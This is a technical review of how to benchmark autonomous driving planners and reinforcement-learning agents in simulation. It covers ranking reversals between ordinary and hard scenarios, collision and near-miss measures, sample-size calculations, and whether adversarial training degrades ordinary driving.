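*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) compared eight planners in CARLA, scoring each on 17 types of short encounter and on longer routes from four benchmarks. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and broken traffic rules.

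| Planner | Short encounters | Long routes |
|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 55.9 | 53.6 |
| PDM-Lite | 53.1 | 72.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 53.0 | 75.1 |
| CaRL | 42.8 | 74.4 |
| MTR+MPC | 30.4 | 20.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 29.8 | 27.6 |
| InterFuser | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| TCP | 14.7 | 21.9 |

The same four of the eight planners rank highest on both tests, so either test separates the strong planners from the weak ones. But within the top four, five of the six pairs change order. TF++ falls from first to fourth, and CaRL, the only one of the eight trained by reinforcement learning, rises from fourth to second.

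This comparison is between brief tests of a single skill and sustained driving. It doesn't cleanly separate hard scenarios from ordinary ones, because the long routes also have dense traffic and dangerous encounters. Atasever and colleagues suggest that small errors add up on a long route, which hurts TF++ because it has to work out its surroundings from a camera and laser scanner. The other three agents receive exact information from the simulator.

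TF++ fell so far behind first place mostly because of one of the four long-route benchmarks, where it completed only 4.6 percent of the distance, compared with at least 89 percent on each of the other three. That looks more like a specific breakdown than a general weakness. Without this benchmark, TF++ would still come fourth, but its gap to first place would shrink from about 21 points to 6.

CaRL's low rank on short encounters is also due mainly to two of the 17 scenario types, which account for more than half of its gap to TF++. CaRL completed less than a fifth of the route in both types, one of which is a left turn at traffic lights. When scores are averaged over only a few scenario types, one planner's inability to handle a single task can change the ranking.

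### Noise, different strengths or selection?

To show that the ranking of two agents reverses, we have to show that one is better in ordinary scenarios and the other is better in hard ones, so both gaps must be larger than chance would explain. If the ordinary test can't separate two agents, their order on it is close to random and will disagree with their order on the hard test about half the time. Six agents that the ordinary test can't separate form 15 pairs, of which seven or eight would appear to reverse.

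SAC and PPO with the basic input could be such a case. Another is the comparison of PPO and PDM on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-made nuPlan scenarios, where Distelzweig and colleagues' PPO agent scored 42.10 and PDM scored 41.68. A difference of 0.4 points on 80 scenarios is a tie, although they report that PPO surpasses PDM. PDM's 25-point lead over PPO on Val14 disappears on interPlan.

The reversal on BehaviorBench is much less likely to be noise. Judging by the goal rates, the gap between PDM and PPO has a standard error of about 1.5 points on each set. With IDM traffic, PDM leads by 4.9 points on the random set, or about three standard errors, and PPO leads by 23 points on the interactive set, or about 15 standard errors. These standard errors account only for the choice of scenarios, not for variation between training runs. Distelzweig and colleagues did not repeat the training because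 of its cost, so a PPO agent from another run might not overtake PDM, or might beat it on both sets.

If noise is unlikely to explain a change in ranking, the next step is to find what the winning agent does differently. PDM cannot change lanes, so it should get stuck more often in busy traffic, and its goal rate does drop from 68 to 25 percent. An explanation like this is more convincing if it is stated before the test and also holds for scenarios from another source.

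The way hard scenarios are selected can make a real difference in agents' strengths look larger or smaller. On BehaviorBench, the gap might shrink or disappear if the interactivity score gave more weight to sudden braking and none to lane changes. Testers can check for this by selecting the hard scenarios in two or three unrelated ways and seeing whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Which ranking should decide?

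A tester can calculate what share of hard scenarios in a mixed test would reverse the ranking of two agents. With IDM traffic, PDM leads by 4.90 points on the random set and trails by 22.70 on the interactive set. The two agents' scores are equal when interactive scenarios make up 4.90 / (4.90 + 22.70), or about 18 percent, of the mix. With cautious drivers, that share is only about 3 percent.

A company choosing an agent for ordinary roads can compare this crossing point with the share of hard encounters it expects. The ordinary ranking is the better guide if the expected share is far below the crossing point, and the hard ranking is better if it is far above. Near the crossing point, the choice depends on the exact share, which nobody knows well, so the company should measure the frequencies or use importance weights. The better choice of agent can differ between a quiet suburb and a crowded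 city centre.

The company also has to decide which measure to rank the agents by. If it is mainly concerned about causing crashes, it should compare collision rates, and the point where the combined scores cross is irrelevant.

An authority that sets a minimum standard has less use for either ranking, because it needs to know whether an agent is good enough at each kind of encounter. PPO's first place on SafeBench's dangerous scenarios would not make up for its last place in the two situations that require steering around an obstacle, or for colliding in 60 percent of all the dangerous scenarios.

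Developers can sometimes combine agents instead of choosing between them. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that uses PDM until none of PDM's options is acceptable, then switches to PPO. With IDM traffic, the hybrid scored 65.8 on the random set and 48.5 on the interactive one, and caused collisions in 0.8 and 0.5 percent of scenarios. It scored higher and caused fewer collisions than either PDM or PPO alone on both sets. These results somewhat overstate its performance, because it picks among PPO's actions using the benchmark's own scoring formula. Among replayed human drivers, it still caused a collision in 14.6 percent of the interactive scenarios, nearly five times as often as PDM.

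## Which outcome should be compared: collisions, near misses or a combined score?

PDM and PPO swapped ranks on BehaviorBench only in the combined score, not in at-fault collisions or completed drives. The choice of outcome, like the choice of scenarios, can therefore affect which agent ranks higher, and no outcome measures everything.

| Outcome | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
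| Collisions per run | Share of runs that end in a collision | How far the agent drove and how bad the crash was |
| Collisions per distance | Collisions divided by kilometres driven | Whether those kilometres were easy |
| At-fault collisions | Collisions that a rule blames on the agent | Crashes that another driver caused but the agent could have avoided |
| Collision severity | Impact speed or expected injury | How often collisions happen |
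| Minimum distance | Smallest gap to another road user during the run | Speed |
| Time to collision | Time until contact if nobody changes speed or direction | Close following at equal speeds |
| Total reward | Sum of all rewards and penalties in the run | Whether a low total comes from crashing or from waiting |
| Combined score | Several measures in one number | Which of them changed |

Suppose two agents each collide in 10 of 1,000 runs. One drives 400 metres per run on average, while the other often stops early and drives only 200. They have the same collision rate per run, but the agent that stops early has 50 collisions per 1,000 kilometres and the other has 25.

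Counting collisions also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, Knipling shows that among police-reported crashes involving large trucks in the United States, the 11 percent with a death or a definite injury caused 80 to 90 percent of the known harm.

### Measuring how close a run came

A near miss is a run that comes close to a collision without having one. Testers need a threshold to say how close is close enough, and time to collision is a common choice:

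time to collision = gap / closing speed

Minimum distance ignores closing speed, so it gives the same result for a car 2 metres from a cyclist whether the car is closing at 1 metre per second, with 2 seconds left before a collision, or at 10 metres per second, with only 0.2 seconds left. Time to collision misses the risk when a car follows 2 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, because the gap never shrinks and the time to collision is infinite. For road users whose paths cross, testers can use post-encroachment time, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time between one road user leaving the crossing area and the other arriving there.

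The thresholds are partly a matter of convention. The driving benchmark *AgentDrive* (2026) classifies runs by their lowest time to collision, with a limit of 0.5 seconds for unsafe runs and 1 second for near misses. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no agreement on which threshold means danger, except at very low values, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. That paper considers such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity, but not for calculating an absolute risk of collision.

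Agents with the same collision count can still differ in how close they come to colliding in their other runs. Suppose agents E and F each collide twice in 100 hazardous scenarios. In the other 98, E's smallest gap averages 3 metres and F's averages 1.5. F leaves less room for error, so a wobbling cyclist or slightly slower braking would probably cause more additional collisions for F than for E.

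If each agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, about 16 runs per agent are enough to detect the difference between the averages. With true collision rates of 1 and 2 percent, telling the agents apart by collisions alone would take about 2,300 runs per agent, using the planning formula from earlier.

This advantage shrinks if most scenarios are harmless, because the gaps then depend mainly on where the cyclist happened to start. Whether an agent passes at 30 metres or 40 makes little difference to safety, so the tester can count every gap above, say, 5 metres as 5, or use a score that falls steeply with distance, like the one Ding and colleagues used to train their generator.

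### Adding or multiplying

A combined score can let fast or smooth driving make up for a collision. Suppose avoiding collisions has a weight of 0.4, progress 0.4 and comfort 0.2, and each is scored from 0 to 1. One car clips a cyclist, then drives smoothly to its goal. Another brakes sharply for the cyclist and covers only 30 percent of the route before time runs out.

| | No collision | Progress | Comfort | Weighted sum | Multiplicative score |
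|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that hits the cyclist | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Car that brakes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Under the weighted sum, the car that hit the cyclist ranks first. The multiplicative score multiplies the weighted average of progress and comfort by a collision term that is zero if the car collides, so any collision makes the whole score zero. BehaviorBench's score is multiplicative, while SafeBench's is a weighted sum of ten measures. Total reward is also a sum, so its ranking depends on the size of the collision penalty the designer chose.

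Multiplying stops good driving from making up for a crash within a run, but averaging over runs allows it again. An agent that crashes in 10 percent of its runs and drives perfectly in the rest averages 0.90, while one that never crashes but drives slowly might average 0.85. Testers should therefore report the collision rate alongside any combined score.

### How many runs does a graded outcome save?

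A graded outcome can show that one agent did better than another even when both succeed. N-SCORE, the sequential test from *Beyond Binary Success*, uses this extra information and works rather like a series of bets.

The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new agent is better. After each pair of runs, the stake changes by this rule:

new stake = old stake × [1 + *ξ* × (new agent's score − old agent's score)]

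Both scores and the size of the bet, *ξ*, lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets *ξ* using only earlier results. If the new agent is no better on average, the stake can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new agent better. If *ξ* is 0.5 and the new agent scores 0.4 higher every time, each pair multiplies the stake by 1.2, and the stake passes 20 after 17 pairs.

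Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing results from robot arms on ten household tasks, five in simulation and five on real hardware. They compared a policy trained from scratch on a single task with one pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned. The graded outcome was partial credit for completing parts of a task, with six to eight possible scores.

| Total runs needed | Fixed-size test | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
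|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five real tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Partial credit reduced the number of runs by 70 percent in simulation and 43 percent on hardware, compared with the fixed-size test. Those percentages depend on the size of the fixed test, which was an arbitrary 50 runs per policy for the hardware tasks. STEP is a more informative comparison because it also stops early. Partial credit needed 53 percent fewer runs than STEP in simulation and 24 percent fewer on hardware.

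The saving came from the choice of outcome rather than from a more efficient statistical test. When N-SCORE used only success and failure, it needed 1,488 simulated runs, more than STEP needed.

These robot policies learned from demonstrations, but Snyder and colleagues also compared reinforcement-learning agents by total reward on seven simulated tasks, such as walking and pushing an object. Separating PPO from DDPG on all seven took 894 runs, compared with 14,000 for fixed tests of 1,000 runs per agent on each task. Comparing SAC with TD3 took 2,758 runs, including 2,000 on the pendulum task, which was too easy to separate them.

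None of these experiments measured safety, and they also show that a graded outcome can measure something different from the success rate. On two hardware tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, partial credit separated the policies within 36 runs each, while 50 runs were not enough to separate their success rates. A policy that gets further through a task may not finish it more often, and similarly an agent that keeps larger gaps may not crash less often.

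### Do near misses predict crashes?

Most of the evidence on this comes from human drivers. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used recordings of 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from 100 instrumented cars. They defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

In a regression model of human drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23 percent higher crash frequency. Adding near-crashes to the crash data gave more precise estimates of how much various factors raise a driver's risk, but the estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. If trained agents behave the same way, counting near misses would tend to understate how much more dangerous one agent is than another.

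*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar link when comparing road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, had more police-reported crashes over ten years, even after allowing for road type and ramps. But the coefficient for hard braking was roughly ten times larger in Virginia than in California, so a given amount of hard braking doesn't correspond to a fixed number of crashes.

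That study compares roads rather than drivers. A junction where many people brake hard is probably dangerous, but an agent that brakes hard more often than another may avoid more collisions.

Knipling argues that near misses are a poor guide to serious crashes. In the recordings that Guo and colleagues used, only 12 of the 69 crashes were reported to the police, because the definition of a crash included any contact. Crashes and near-crashes also began differently. Collisions with fixed objects and other single-vehicle events made up 54 percent of the crashes but about 8 percent of the near-crashes. Across 54 possible triggers, such as an object in the road, the correlation between how often each one led to a crash and how often it led to a near-crash was only 0.18.

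Drivers reacted before 95 percent of the near-crashes but only 66 percent of the crashes. Guo and colleagues don't regard this as evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes, because they treat the reaction as what determines how an event ends. Knipling objects that a missing reaction is often the cause, as when a driver falls asleep. A trained agent that fails to notice a pedestrian likewise won't brake or swerve, so a test that counts evasive manoeuvres will miss the danger until the agent hits someone. Minimum distance would record the agent's near misses, because it doesn't depend on a reaction.

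More recent work supports a limited use of near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger driving study. It concluded that near-crashes can inform models of moderate- and high-severity events, but that more work is needed on how well they predict extreme crashes.

Testers of simulated agents can check directly whether near misses track collisions. They can run several agents on hazardous scenarios until each has had many collisions, then see whether the agents with more near misses also crash more. If they do, near misses are a reasonable substitute in tests where collisions are too rare to compare agents.

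### Could a careful driver have avoided the collision?

Even collisions can mislead when another road user is trying to cause them. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a collision against the tested car only if a careful and competent human driver would have avoided it. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping.

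To decide whether to attribute a collision to the tested car, the researchers record the collision and replay the attacking vehicle's exact movements against a computer model of a careful driver. The model follows the same path as the tested car but controls its own braking. If the model avoids the collision, the researchers attribute the original collision to the tested car.

A tested car fails by this standard if it hits a car that a careful driver could have avoided, even if the other driver was at fault. For example, most people would blame a driver who cuts in illegally 20 metres ahead, but a careful driver behind could often still brake in time.

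The share of collisions that the careful-driver model could avoid varied widely between scenario generators. It was 7 percent for STRIVE, 45 percent for SafeSim and 89 percent for CARS, the researchers' own generator. A tester who counted raw collisions in STRIVE's scenarios would mostly count crashes that the model couldn't prevent either.

The result depends somewhat on the model of a careful driver. Two alternative models avoided 80 and 97 percent of the collisions from CARS, and all three models avoided the same 74 percent. The models can only brake, so a collision may count as unavoidable even if a driver could have escaped it by steering. This is probably one reason the main model avoided only 58 percent at roundabouts. The replay can also make a collision look avoidable when it wasn't, because the attacker doesn't respond when the careful driver brakes earlier than the tested car did.

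The percentage of collisions that are avoidable can't rank agents on its own, because it is a share of collisions rather than of runs. An agent with very few collisions could still have a high percentage. Suppose one agent collides in 40 percent of runs and half of those collisions are avoidable, while another collides in 30 percent of runs and 90 percent of those collisions are avoidable. The first agent has avoidable collisions in 20 percent of runs and the second in 27 percent, so the second does worse on avoidable collisions even though it collides less often overall.

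Xiao and colleagues trained the attacking vehicle with reinforcement learning, but the planners they tested were diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The attribution method should work equally well for reinforcement-learning agents, because it needs only the recorded collision. It would need new driver models for encounters with cyclists and pedestrians, which the study didn't include.

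### Are the hard scenarios hard for every planner?

The outcome being measured also affects which scenarios a tester regards as hard. A cyclist who appears suddenly makes a scenario hard if the outcome is collisions, while a traffic jam makes it hard if the outcome is progress. If the outcome is distance from a human driver's path, a scenario can look hard just because the planner chose a different but equally safe route.

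In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same scenarios are hard for different planners. They first compared five planners on NAVSIM, counting a scenario as failed if the benchmark's combined score was zero. Any two planners shared only 17 to 44 percent of their failures.

They then compared two planners, Poutine and RAP, on 151 unusual driving scenes from Waymo. They used three outcomes: the average distance between the planned path and an expert's path over five seconds, an existing score based on human ratings, and their own new measure. For the new measure, people judged whether the planner's path added any unsafe behaviour (a "threat") compared with the expert's.

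Sun and colleagues report that the planners shared 56 percent of the scenes classed as hard by distance, 25 percent of those classed as hard by human rating and 73 percent of those classed as hard by added threats. They conclude that added threats identify hard scenes more reliably. But the sets of hard scenes differ greatly in size, and large sets overlap more by chance. The last column below shows the overlap expected if each planner's hard scenes were picked at random from the 151.

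| What makes a scene hard | Hard scenes for Poutine | Hard scenes for RAP | Shared | Share of RAP's hard scenes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from expert, worst 10% | 16 | 16 | 9 | 56% | 11% |
| Human rating, worst 10% | 16 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Human rating, worst 50% | 76 | 76 | 53 | 70% | 50% |
| Any added threat | 80 | 63 | 46 | 73% | 53% |

Distance from the expert did best compared with chance, with about five times the expected overlap. Added threats did about as well as the worst half of the human ratings. Sun and colleagues object that half the scenes is too many to count as unusually hard, but added threats also marked about half of Poutine's scenes. The 73 percent figure is also the more favourable one, since the same 46 scenes are only 58 percent of Poutine's set.

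The ranking of the planners also depended on which outcome was compared. Poutine stayed closer to the expert's path, with an average distance of 2.44 metres compared with 2.62 for RAP. But Poutine added a threat in 65 percent of scenes, and RAP in 51 percent. Many of these threats concerned driving quality. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17 percent of scenes for Poutine and 9 percent for RAP.

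This study mostly covers planners that learned from human driving. ReCogDrive, one of the five planners tested on NAVSIM, was also trained with reinforcement learning, as was the published version of Poutine. But Sun and colleagues tested their own copy of Poutine, which performed like its base version, so its results may not reflect the reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues want a measure that finds the same hard scenes for every planner. Such a measure, like SafeBench's selection rule, is better for finding shared weaknesses than for comparing planners. The low overlap between planners' hard scenes on NAVSIM could be useful for comparison if it reflects real differences in what the planners do badly. A tester who wants to compare collision rates should choose hard scenarios by collision risk, since a set chosen by low combined scores may be full of traffic jams.

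## Do agents that improve on hard scenarios still handle ordinary ones?

A developer whose agent crashes in hard scenarios will often train it on more of them. The retrained agent may then crash less in those scenarios but brake for no reason in ordinary traffic or fail to finish ordinary trips. In the driving experiments that tested both kinds of scenario, crude attacks during training made ordinary driving worse, while better-designed attacks improved performance in both. None of these experiments could rule out an increase in rare collisions in ordinary traffic.

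### How training on danger changes ordinary driving

An agent can learn to brake needlessly even if it learns perfectly from its training data. Suppose another car may cut in front of it. Keeping its speed earns the agent 10 points if the other car stays in its lane and costs it 20 if the car cuts in. Braking earns 4 points either way. If *q* is the chance of a cut-in, keeping speed earns on average

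10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* = 10 − 30*q*

which is better than braking only if *q* is below 20 percent. On the road, *q* might be 1 percent, so the agent should keep its speed. If half of its training encounters contain an attack, it does better by braking every time. An agent that can't tell attackers from other drivers will keep this habit on the road, where it earns 4 points per encounter instead of 9.7.

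Scenarios with unavoidable crashes cause a different problem. An agent learns by comparing the results of different actions, but if it crashes whatever it does, every action earns about the same penalty and it learns nothing about avoiding crashes. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenarios make agents overly cautious and can cause training to collapse.

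Agents can also overfit to one kind of attack. *CAT* (2023) introduced a method for training driving agents against simulated attackers, with only one attacking vehicle per scene. An agent could do well by avoiding that vehicle without learning to handle two attackers that close in together. Testers can check for this by running trained agents against several kinds of attack, as *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does.

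### An early test that pooled the results

In *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, Rana and Malhi (2021) trained DQN agents on five simulated tasks, including lane changes, roundabouts and U-turns. For each task and traffic density, one agent trained in regular traffic and another trained among drivers who accelerated and steered erratically. The researchers then tested both agents in both kinds of traffic. The agents trained in risky traffic earned more reward on every task, and their advantage grew as the traffic became denser.

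But Rana and Malhi pooled the rewards from the tests in regular and risky traffic. If training in risky traffic raised an agent's reward by 10 points in risky traffic and lowered it by 4 in regular traffic, the pooled result would show an average gain of 3. They don't report a collision rate or a separate result for regular traffic, so the experiment can't show whether the agents became worse at ordinary driving.

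### Fewer crashes or less driving?

The experiment in *CAT* kept the two results apart. It used 500 recorded Waymo scenes with complex interactions between vehicles, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers trained TD3 agents in four ways:

- With replayed traffic, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.
- With rule-based attacks, a hand-written program replaced recorded paths with attacks.
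- With fixed attacks, a generator prepared the attacks before training, aiming them at the path that the human driver had taken.
- With adaptive attacks, the generator aimed at the agent's own recent driving. It considered 32 possible paths for the attacker and chose one that was both plausible and likely to cause a collision.

The ordinary test replayed the recorded traffic in the 100 test scenes. For the hard test, the adaptive generator added an attack to each scene.

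| Training | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crash rate, hard | Route completed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Adaptive attacks | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Training with rule-based attacks reduced the crash rate on ordinary scenes by about a fifth, but the agent covered much less of its route. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives about 27 crashes per 100 full routes with replay training and 25 with rule-based attacks, so most of the apparent improvement came from driving less. Training with adaptive attacks lowered the figure to about 19 with almost no loss of progress, so that agent did drive more safely on these scenes.

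The hard results are less reliable for comparing the agents, because the generator created new attacks for each agent and one agent had already trained against that generator. The ordinary test also differs from everyday driving. Like BehaviorBench's random set, it comes from recordings with a lot of interaction, and its replayed vehicles can't react to the agent.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) introduced another generator, SAGE, and also measured the agents' speed. These are the results on SAGE's most aggressive attacks:

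| Training | Collision rate | Route completed | Speed compared with replay training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 44% | 62% | 100% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 50% | 68% |
| CAT's adaptive attacks | 37% | 58% | 78% |
| SAGE's attacks | 31% | 69% | 102% |

The agent trained on rule-based attacks had a collision rate almost as low as that of the agent trained with SAGE, but it drove about a third slower and completed only half of its route. Its collision rate was low partly because it never reached some of the hazards.

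The agent trained on CAT's attacks also drove more slowly in this test and completed less of its route than the replay-trained agent. In the original experiment, it had completed more of its route than the replay-trained agent on the hard test. This test used attacks from a different generator, so a training method's measured drawbacks can depend on which attacks the tester uses.

### Can training improve both results?

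SAGE starts with realistic behaviour and gradually makes the attacks more aggressive and more frequent, to keep the agent from adapting to them at the expense of normal driving. According to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, the resulting agent also did best overall in ordinary replayed traffic.

Mei and colleagues focus on making the attacks avoidable. A rule-based expert, which knows exactly where the other vehicles will go, tries to drive through each candidate attack. They then train the generator to prefer attacks that the expert survives. This reduced the share of unavoidable attacks from about 4 percent to 0.1 percent. The remaining attacks were just as close, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after.

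The full method also predicts how likely the agent is to succeed in each scene and more often picks scenes where the agent is likely to fail. The chance of creating a new attack at the start of an episode rises from zero to 90 percent halfway through training, so the agent first learns to drive in ordinary traffic.

The researchers trained TD3 agents on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others, with and without attacks.

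| Training | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crash rate, hard | Route completed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT's attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes picked at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes picked by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

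Each change improved all four results, so better performance in hard scenarios doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse. Some of the improvements are too small to be convincing. Making the attacks solvable lowered the ordinary crash rate by 1.2 points, but results varied by 1.3 to 2.6 points between training runs. The full method's 6.9-point improvement over replay training is stronger evidence. However, by the planning formula used earlier, confirming a gap that size would take about 430 scenes per agent if each agent were tested on separate random scenes. Testing all agents on the same 98 scenes and repeating the training reduces the noise, but 98 scenes cover only a small part of ordinary traffic.

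### Comparing methods in both kinds of traffic

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that predicts how other drivers will respond to the agent and to each other. The tests covered four regular traffic scenarios and two dangerous ones: a left turn across a pedestrian crossing, and a motorway where another car suddenly stops or cuts in.

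Each agent was apparently trained and tested in a single scenario. The results can therefore show that a training method works in both kinds of traffic, but not that an agent trained on motorway emergencies can still cross an ordinary junction.

In regular traffic, Hu and colleagues combine success and speed in a driving score:

0.8 × success rate + 0.2 × (average speed / maximum speed)

On the longest regular route, we can use this formula to work out each agent's approximate speed from its score and success rate.

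| Method | Collision rate | Success rate | Driving score | Implied share of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 24% | 72% | 0.70 | 62% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier safety method | 12% | 88% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 5% | 95% | 0.90 | 70% |

FNI-RL had half as many collisions as SAC but drove more slowly. The new method had the fewest collisions and drove the fastest, so slow driving can't explain its low collision count.

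On another regular route, with two sets of traffic lights, the new method and a simple rule-based driver both collided in 3 percent of runs, but the new method had a driving score of 0.98 and the rule-based driver 0.83. The exact gap is doubtful because the new method's success rate was 96 percent, which limits its score to about 0.97 under the scoring formula unless the car exceeded the maximum speed.

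In the two dangerous scenarios, the new method had the highest success rate, while FNI-RL was fairly successful but slower. Hu and colleagues plot these results but don't give the rates in the text, so readers can't calculate how much safety each method gained for the speed it lost.

### A gain on hard scenes that lowers the total

A planner's performance can improve on hard scenes while its average over all scenes gets worse. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* when they added components around Drive-JEPA, a camera-based planner, without changing the planner itself. One component is a language model that estimates from the camera images how far the car can go before it has to stop. If the planned path goes more than 3 metres past that point, the system shortens it.

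The researchers tested the system with and without this limit on NAVSIM's ordinary test set. They counted a scene as hard if the original planner collided, left the road, drove against traffic or ran a red light.

| Scenes | Number | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 344 | +3.7 | +1.0 to +6.4 |
| All others | 10,451 | −2.1 | −2.3 to −1.9 |
| Total | 10,795 | −1.9 | −2.1 to −1.7 |

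Hard scenes made up about 3 percent of the test, so the gain on them added only 0.1 points to the average, while the loss on other scenes subtracted 2.0. The gain and loss would cancel out if hard scenes made up about 36 percent of the test.

The added limit made the car stop too early. On the full ordinary test, its progress score fell from 87.4 to 84.7. Its score for avoiding collisions also fell slightly, from 98.9 to 98.6, so stopping earlier did not make the car safer on this test. In some scenes, the language model reported a red light that did not exist.

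The gain on hard scenes may have little to do with how accurately the model represents the road. When Jain and colleagues gave the system distances from unrelated scenes, it did about as well on the hard scenes, which suggests that stopping earlier helped whether or not the stated distance was right. They also call the split between hard and other scenes exploratory. Picking scenes where the original planner failed leaves more room to improve than to get worse.

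### Why "no visible difference" is weak evidence

Jain and colleagues could measure a loss of 2 points because they had over 10,000 scenes and a graded score. Detecting an increase in rare collisions is much harder.

Suppose an agent collides in 0.2 percent of ordinary scenarios before retraining. A tester runs the old and retrained versions through 1,000 scenarios each, and each version collides twice. The retrained agent's true collision rate could still be roughly 0.3 percentage points higher than the old agent's, which would make it more than double. The uniform-scenario check on Ding and colleagues' six agents has the same weakness.

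A non-inferiority test is a one-sided version of the margin test that Sheng and colleagues used. Before testing, the tester sets the margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the collision rate. The retrained agent passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is below that margin.

If both agents really have the same collision rate *p*, the number of runs needed per agent is approximately

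*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

The 1.645 is the value for a one-sided significance level of 5 percent, since the tester only needs to rule out an increase. The 0.84 again gives 80 percent power. For a collision rate of 0.2 percent and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the required sample is 6.18 × 0.003992 / 0.001², or about 25,000 runs per agent.

In a test of that size, the old agent should collide about 50 times. The result then depends on how often the retrained agent collides:

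| Collisions, old agent | Collisions, retrained agent | Measured increase | Upper limit of the increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 0.02 points | 0.09 points | Passes |
| 50 | 65 | 0.06 points | 0.13 points | Does not pass |

With 65 collisions, a standard significance test would find no significant difference between the agents. Readers of a report based on that test could easily conclude that ordinary driving was unaffected, even though the results are consistent with an increase of 0.13 percentage points on a collision rate of 0.2 percent.

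With 80 percent power, an equally safe agent still fails a non-inferiority test one time in five, so a failure doesn't prove that the agent became worse. The margin also needs a justification, since 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more collisions per million encounters. Halving the margin to 0.05 points would raise the number of runs to about 100,000 per agent, though importance sampling could reduce that number.

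### Cheaper checks on ordinary scenarios

Checking for lost progress takes far fewer runs. For a measure such as the share of the route completed, the formula uses the variance of the results in place of *p*(1 − *p*). With illustrative values and the same significance level and power, the numbers are:

| Measure | Assumed result for both agents | Largest acceptable loss | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
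| Collision rate | 0.2% | Increase of 0.1 points | About 25,000 |
| Trips completed | 90% | Decrease of 2 points | About 2,800 |
| Average share of route completed | Standard deviation of 10 points | Decrease of 2 points | About 310 |

A few hundred ordinary runs are often enough to find out whether an agent has become too cautious. Every run adds information about progress, whereas only one run in 500 ends in a collision, and testers can accept a much larger change in progress than in collisions. This works as long as the tester measures speed or travel time as well as trip completion, because an agent can complete every trip and still take twice as long.

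These checks can't show that the agent is still safe. If its collision rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, it would complete only about 0.2 percent fewer trips, far less than the 2-point margin. Faster driving could improve the progress results while making collisions more likely.

More test runs also don't remove differences between training runs. In *CAT*, route completion in ordinary scenarios was 72.9 percent with replay training and 72.5 percent with adaptive attacks, each with a stated variation of about 2 points. If those figures came from five training runs per method, and the variation is a standard deviation, adaptive training could still have reduced route completion by up to about 2.8 points. The paper fairly calls the result competitive, but the result doesn't rule out a loss.

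### What a two-part report should state

A two-part report gives the results on hard and ordinary scenarios separately, for the agent before and after retraining. Some researchers already report part of this: *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives collision rate and average speed on both normal and adversarial scenes. A full report should state:

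- where each set of scenarios came from, how the tester chose them and whether the other road users react
- what the agent trained on, including the share of hard scenarios and whether the hard test uses the same generator
- collisions, completed trips and speed on both tests
- the number of runs and trained agents, with a confidence interval for each difference
- the margin for ordinary scenarios, with the reason for choosing it and evidence that the tester fixed it before seeing the results.

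For an imaginary retrained agent, the main results could look like this:

| | Hard scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Test distribution | Attacks from a generator not used in training | Encounters as frequent as in recorded traffic |
| Runs per agent | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Collision rate, before and after | 20% and 12% | 0.20% and 0.22% |
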